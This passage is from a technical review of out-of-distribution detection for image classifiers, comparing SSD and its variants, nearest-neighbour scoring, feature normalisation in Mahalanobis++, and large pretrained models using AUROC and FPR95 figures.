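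ROSS also shows the trade-off, since its user chooses how much noise to add. In one version, a low noise level gave an AUROC of 91.2 on unaltered images and 18.9 under attack. Ten times as much noise lowered the score on unaltered images to 58.8 and raised the score under attack to 50.5.

### Broader benchmarks, mostly without attackers

Common benchmarks have addressed much of the complaint about narrow testing. Stoica and colleagues follow the OpenOOD protocol and test CIFAR-10 detectors on two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets. They also use CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as training data, and average their CIFAR results over three training runs, which the 2020 study did not report doing. The harder datasets are needed because CIFAR-10 detectors based on quite different ideas all score above 99 on SVHN, as *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* notes.

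The standard OpenOOD comparison does not include an attacker, so a detector can rank highly on it and still fail to meet the third of the 2020 recommendations. Stoica and colleagues took their datasets from OpenOOD but based their attacks on other papers.

Detector rankings also still depend on the network. *Open Horizons* (Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues, 2025) compared four detection scores on three pretrained networks, with six CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other four as unknown. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Mahalanobis distance came last with an AUROC of 48.1, worse than guessing. On CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, it came second with 87.7, just behind the best at 88.0.

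## SSD, 2021: detecting outliers without labels, and how later detectors compare

The same Mahalanobis score can work well on one network's features and be useless on another's, so how a network learns its features matters as much as the score. In *SSD*, Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal kept the score, changed the training, and asked what training information an effective OOD detector needs. The best detectors of the time relied on class labels, which people usually have to supply by hand. Detectors trained on unlabelled images alone often did no better than guessing.

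SSD uses only unlabelled in-distribution images, so it needs no OOD examples, a goal named in the 2019 study. However, it only detects unusual images and does not identify what they show. An open-world system built on SSD would still need a classifier, and training one normally takes labels. Not needing labels therefore helps most when the only task is to filter out unusual inputs.

### Learning features by comparison

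SSD learns its features through contrastive training. For each image in a batch, the training program makes two altered views by random cropping, flipping and colour changes. The network learns to produce similar outputs for two views of the same image and dissimilar outputs for views of different images.

If view i comes from the same image as view j, its loss is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ · uⱼ / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(uᵢ · u_k / τ) ]

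Here u is the network's output for a view, scaled to length 1, so the dot product of two outputs is their cosine similarity, between −1 and 1. The sum runs over the other 2N − 1 views in the batch, and the temperature τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Training minimises the NT-Xent (normalised temperature-scaled cross-entropy) loss, which is the average of ℓᵢ over all 2N views.

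For example, a batch of two images gives four views. If τ is 0.5 and a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two views, the fraction in the formula is 6.05 / (6.05 + 2 × 1.22) = 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. If the view is equally similar to all three, the fraction is one third and the loss rises to 1.10.

The formula uses no labels. A classifier can ignore any detail that does not help separate its ten classes, but a contrastive network has to tell one photograph of a dog from another. It therefore probably keeps more detail, some of which may distinguish a dog from the foxes in CIFAR-100.

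### From features to a decision

The outputs u come from a small extra network, the projection head, which SSD discards after training. The detector uses the features just before it, in four steps:

1. Compute the features of the training images and scale each feature vector to length 1.
2. Compute one mean and one covariance matrix for all of them together.
3. Score a new image by the Mahalanobis distance of its scaled features from that mean.
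4. Reject the image if its score exceeds a threshold set on held-out in-distribution images.

The held-out images matter because the mean and covariance fit the images used to compute them slightly too well, so a threshold based on those images would be too strict for new ones.

Lee and colleagues had used a separate mean for each class, which requires labels. An algorithm such as k-means can group neighbouring features into clusters without labels, and Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal tried several numbers of clusters. More clusters improved detection with features from the earlier blocks of the network but worsened it with features from the last block. The last block gave the best detection, so they used a single cluster. This makes sense because contrastive training tends to spread the training images evenly over the sphere of unit-length vectors and doesn't require each class to form a separate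 cluster.

They also examined why Mahalanobis distance beats Euclidean distance on these features. With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, they measured how well each principal direction of the features separates the two datasets on its own. The directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most were the least useful, yet they dominate Euclidean distance. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so the more useful directions count for more.

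### How well it works without labels

In the main comparison with other label-free detectors, the training data is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and the OOD data is either the other CIFAR dataset or SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. Across these four pairs, SSD averaged an AUROC of 88.7, while autoencoders and Deep-SVDD averaged between 26 and 34. Guessing would score 50, and they did worse because they ranked most house numbers as less suspicious than the training photographs. An autoencoder can make this mistake because it can copy a plain picture well even if the picture is unfamiliar.

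With CIFAR-10 as training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, SSD's AUROC was 90.6, the same as for features from a network trained with labels. One network released with the SSD code, also with an AUROC of 90.6, still accepts about half of the CIFAR-100 images when its threshold is set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images (an FPR95 of 51%). With the datasets reversed, SSD's AUROC was only 69.6, probably because a single cluster covering 100 varied classes leaves less space outside it for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

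*SSD* reports that its features beat supervised ones on 56% of 16 dataset pairs. The main results table lists 23 pairs. Excluding those that use LSUN, Places365 or ImageNet-O as OOD data leaves 16, and SSD leads on nine of them. However, the paper's figures for ImageNet as training data conflict. With textures as the OOD images, the main table gives 95.4 for SSD and 85.1 for the supervised network, whereas the appendix gives 85.4 and 95.4. The columns appear to be swapped in one of the tables. With the appendix figures, SSD leads on eight of the 16 pairs. Both counts suggest that SSD roughly matches supervised features, but neither shows that it is generally better.

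CSI, a method other researchers developed at about the same time, also trains contrastively without labels. It also treats strongly changed versions of an image, such as rotated copies, as different images and pushes their features apart. CSI averaged 94.3, better than SSD's 90.0, on one-class anomaly detection, where one CIFAR-10 class counts as normal and the other nine as outliers. A likely reason is that the even spread of features over the sphere makes outliers harder to isolate when the normal data is a single class.

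All these tests use unaltered images. *SSD* includes no tests against attacks, although the 2020 study had shown that an attacker could usually get photographs past a Mahalanobis detector.

### Adding a few outliers, or labels

Someone who runs a detector may have seen a few examples of the inputs it should reject. SSDk uses one to five images from each class of the expected OOD data. It computes a second mean and covariance from them and subtracts the distance to this second cluster:

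score = (z − μ_in)ᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (z − μ_in) − (z − μ_OOD)ᵀ S_OOD⁻¹ (z − μ_OOD)

Suppose two images both lie at a squared distance of 12 from the training data, but one is at a squared distance of 15 from the known OOD samples and the other at 5. SSD gives them the same score. SSDk subtracts the distance to the OOD samples, giving −3 and 7, so the image closer to those samples gets the higher outlier score.

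So few images are not enough to determine a covariance matrix. Five images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes make 50, while the ResNet-50 used in these tests produces 2,048 features per image. The ordinary estimate would have no variance in most directions and no inverse. SSDk therefore adds altered copies of each sample and uses a shrunk estimate, S_OOD, which blends the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction.

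With CIFAR-100 as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, these few images raised the AUROC from 69.6 to about 78. They came from the same dataset as the OOD test images, so the gain applies to the kind of outlier the user already expects.

SSD+ uses labels where they exist. Its loss treats all views with the same label as partners, not only the two views of one image:

ℓᵢ = −log [ mean_{p∈P(i)} exp(uᵢ · u_p / τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(uᵢ · u_k / τ) ]

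P(i) is the set of other views in the batch with the same label as view i. The scoring stays the same. SSD+ averaged an AUROC of 92.4 over the four pairs, compared with 91.6 for the best earlier method and 88.7 for SSD. Labels therefore added 3.7 points, but the lead over earlier supervised detectors was small.

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

SSD+ soon became a standard of comparison. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) called it a strong baseline and replaced its scoring step. Like SSD+, their method scales the features to length 1, but it then measures the Euclidean distance from a new image to its k-th nearest training image. A large distance means few training images lie nearby. They set k to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

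This score makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, whereas the Mahalanobis score assumes a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. If the training features form a ring, for example, their mean lies in the empty middle. An image whose features fall at that mean gets a perfect Mahalanobis score, even though no training image is near it. The neighbour-based score would flag the image because its nearest neighbours are far away.

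Sun and colleagues compared the two scores on the same networks, trained with the supervised contrastive loss. The table gives the FPR95, in percent.

| Training data | OOD images | SSD+ | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 13.0 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (Places365) | 28.4 | 23.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of five sources | 16.52 | 11.07 |
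| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 45.5 | 38.8 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 36.4 | 15.6 |
| ImageNet | Scenes (Places365) | 81.2 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet | Average of four sources | 63.24 | 38.47 |

The nearest-neighbour detector did worse than SSD only on house-number images, and on ImageNet it did better by an average of 24.77 points. It was also faster on ImageNet, taking about 10 milliseconds per image compared with SSD's 28, and it worked almost as well with a random 1% of the training images as with all of them. CSI did worse than both on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 24.16%. Sun and colleagues left CSI out of the ImageNet test because training it would have taken three months on eight GPUs.

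They attribute the gap to the Gaussian assumption, which they expect to fit worse as the number of classes grows. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that each class's features are Gaussian. That test is weak support on its own, because with thousands of images even small departures from a Gaussian lead to rejection, and it does not measure how much those departures harm detection.

Sun and colleagues also may not have tested SSD+ as published. They describe it as fitting one Gaussian to each class, but the published method fits a single Gaussian to all the training images. If their tests followed that description, their results show nearest neighbours outperforming a variant of SSD+, and the margin over the original may differ.

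### Why the length of the features matters

The Mahalanobis score had a reputation for inconsistency well before this. Tajwar (2021) compared four detectors on 16 dataset pairs without tuning any of them on OOD samples, and none was consistently best. Mahalanobis distance beat the classifier's confidence on 14 pairs in one setting but on only seven in another.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace much of this inconsistency to the length of the feature vectors. Under a Gaussian model with many dimensions, the vectors should all have about the same length, but in many networks the lengths vary widely, both within and between classes. Images with short vectors then get low scores, whether or not they are in-distribution.

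They demonstrated the effect on a network trained on ImageNet by rescaling the features of OOD images and leaving the rest unchanged. When they doubled the length of the feature vectors, the detector caught every OOD image. When they halved it or replaced the features with zeros, the detector missed every one. Pictures of a single colour and other simple synthetic images tend to have short feature vectors, which helps explain why the score can miss images that look easy to reject.

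To fix this, Müller and Hein scale all features to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. SSD had already done this in 2021, and they cite SSD+ as one of the few methods that combine the scaling with the Mahalanobis score. Such methods also scale vectors during training, so it is natural to do the same at test time. Müller and Hein found that scaling also helps networks trained in other ways, so it is useful to people who download trained models.

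They tested 44 ImageNet models on five OOD datasets. Scaling improved the Mahalanobis score on 41 models and lowered its average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 48.9% for nearest neighbours. Two of the three exceptions were models whose feature lengths already hardly varied, as expected from the explanation.

Some of the largest gains came on networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss, which SSD+ also uses. That loss depends only on the direction of the output vectors, so it does little to constrain the length of the features directly. The table shows the average FPR95, in percent, for five such networks. Both Mahalanobis columns use a mean for each class and a shared covariance, as Lee and colleagues did.

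| Training data and network | Mahalanobis, original length | Mahalanobis, length 1 | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 78.7 | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 81.8 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 93.8 | 63.5 | 66.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 68.0 | 66.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 95.5 | 44.5 | 47.0 |

With features of length 1, the Mahalanobis score does slightly better than nearest neighbours on four of the five networks, which weakens the case against the Gaussian model. The features may well fail a test of normality, but a Gaussian model with class means and a shared covariance is accurate enough to match a method that assumes nothing about the distribution's shape. The result also suggests that the large ImageNet gap in the 2022 comparison came partly from how SSD+ was fitted to 1,000 classes, though the two studies used different OOD images.

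### Large pretrained models

SSD trains a new network for each in-distribution dataset. Within months, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) asked in *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-Domain Data* whether this training is necessary, since a detector could instead use features from a network already trained on other images.

Müller and Hein make a similar case for models that are already trained. Their version of SSD+, applied to an existing ResNet-50 trained with the supervised contrastive loss, missed between 65.7% and 67.8% of the OOD images. Two large pretrained models with the scaled Mahalanobis score missed 18.4% and 18.6%. Those two figures match their results on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet that its creators checked for in-distribution images.

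Müller and Hein also departed from the published SSD+, which uses a single cluster. They sorted the features into 100, 500 or 1,000 groups with k-means and used one covariance for all groups. The choice of clusters cannot explain most of the gap, because a contrastively trained ResNet-50 with a mean for each labelled class still missed 59.6% of the outliers in NINCO.

The main difference is the networks. The model that missed 18.4% is a ConvNeXt V2, a much larger and newer network that was first trained on an extended ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. It classifies 88.2% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 78.7% for the ResNet-50. A ConvNeXt V2 of the same size trained only on the standard 1,000 categories missed 43.0%, although it also used smaller input images. The comparison therefore shows the value of better features more than any flaw in how SSD+ scores them.

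Results on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern. With the scaled Mahalanobis score, a small vision transformer pretrained on the extended ImageNet missed 18.6% of OOD images on average, while three networks without such pretraining missed between 67.7% and 74.5%. The pretrained network's result is harder to interpret because its many pretraining categories may include the kinds of objects treated as OOD in the test. That overlap helps a user who only wants to reject those objects, but the result doesn't show how the detector would handle objects that are also absent from the pretraining data.
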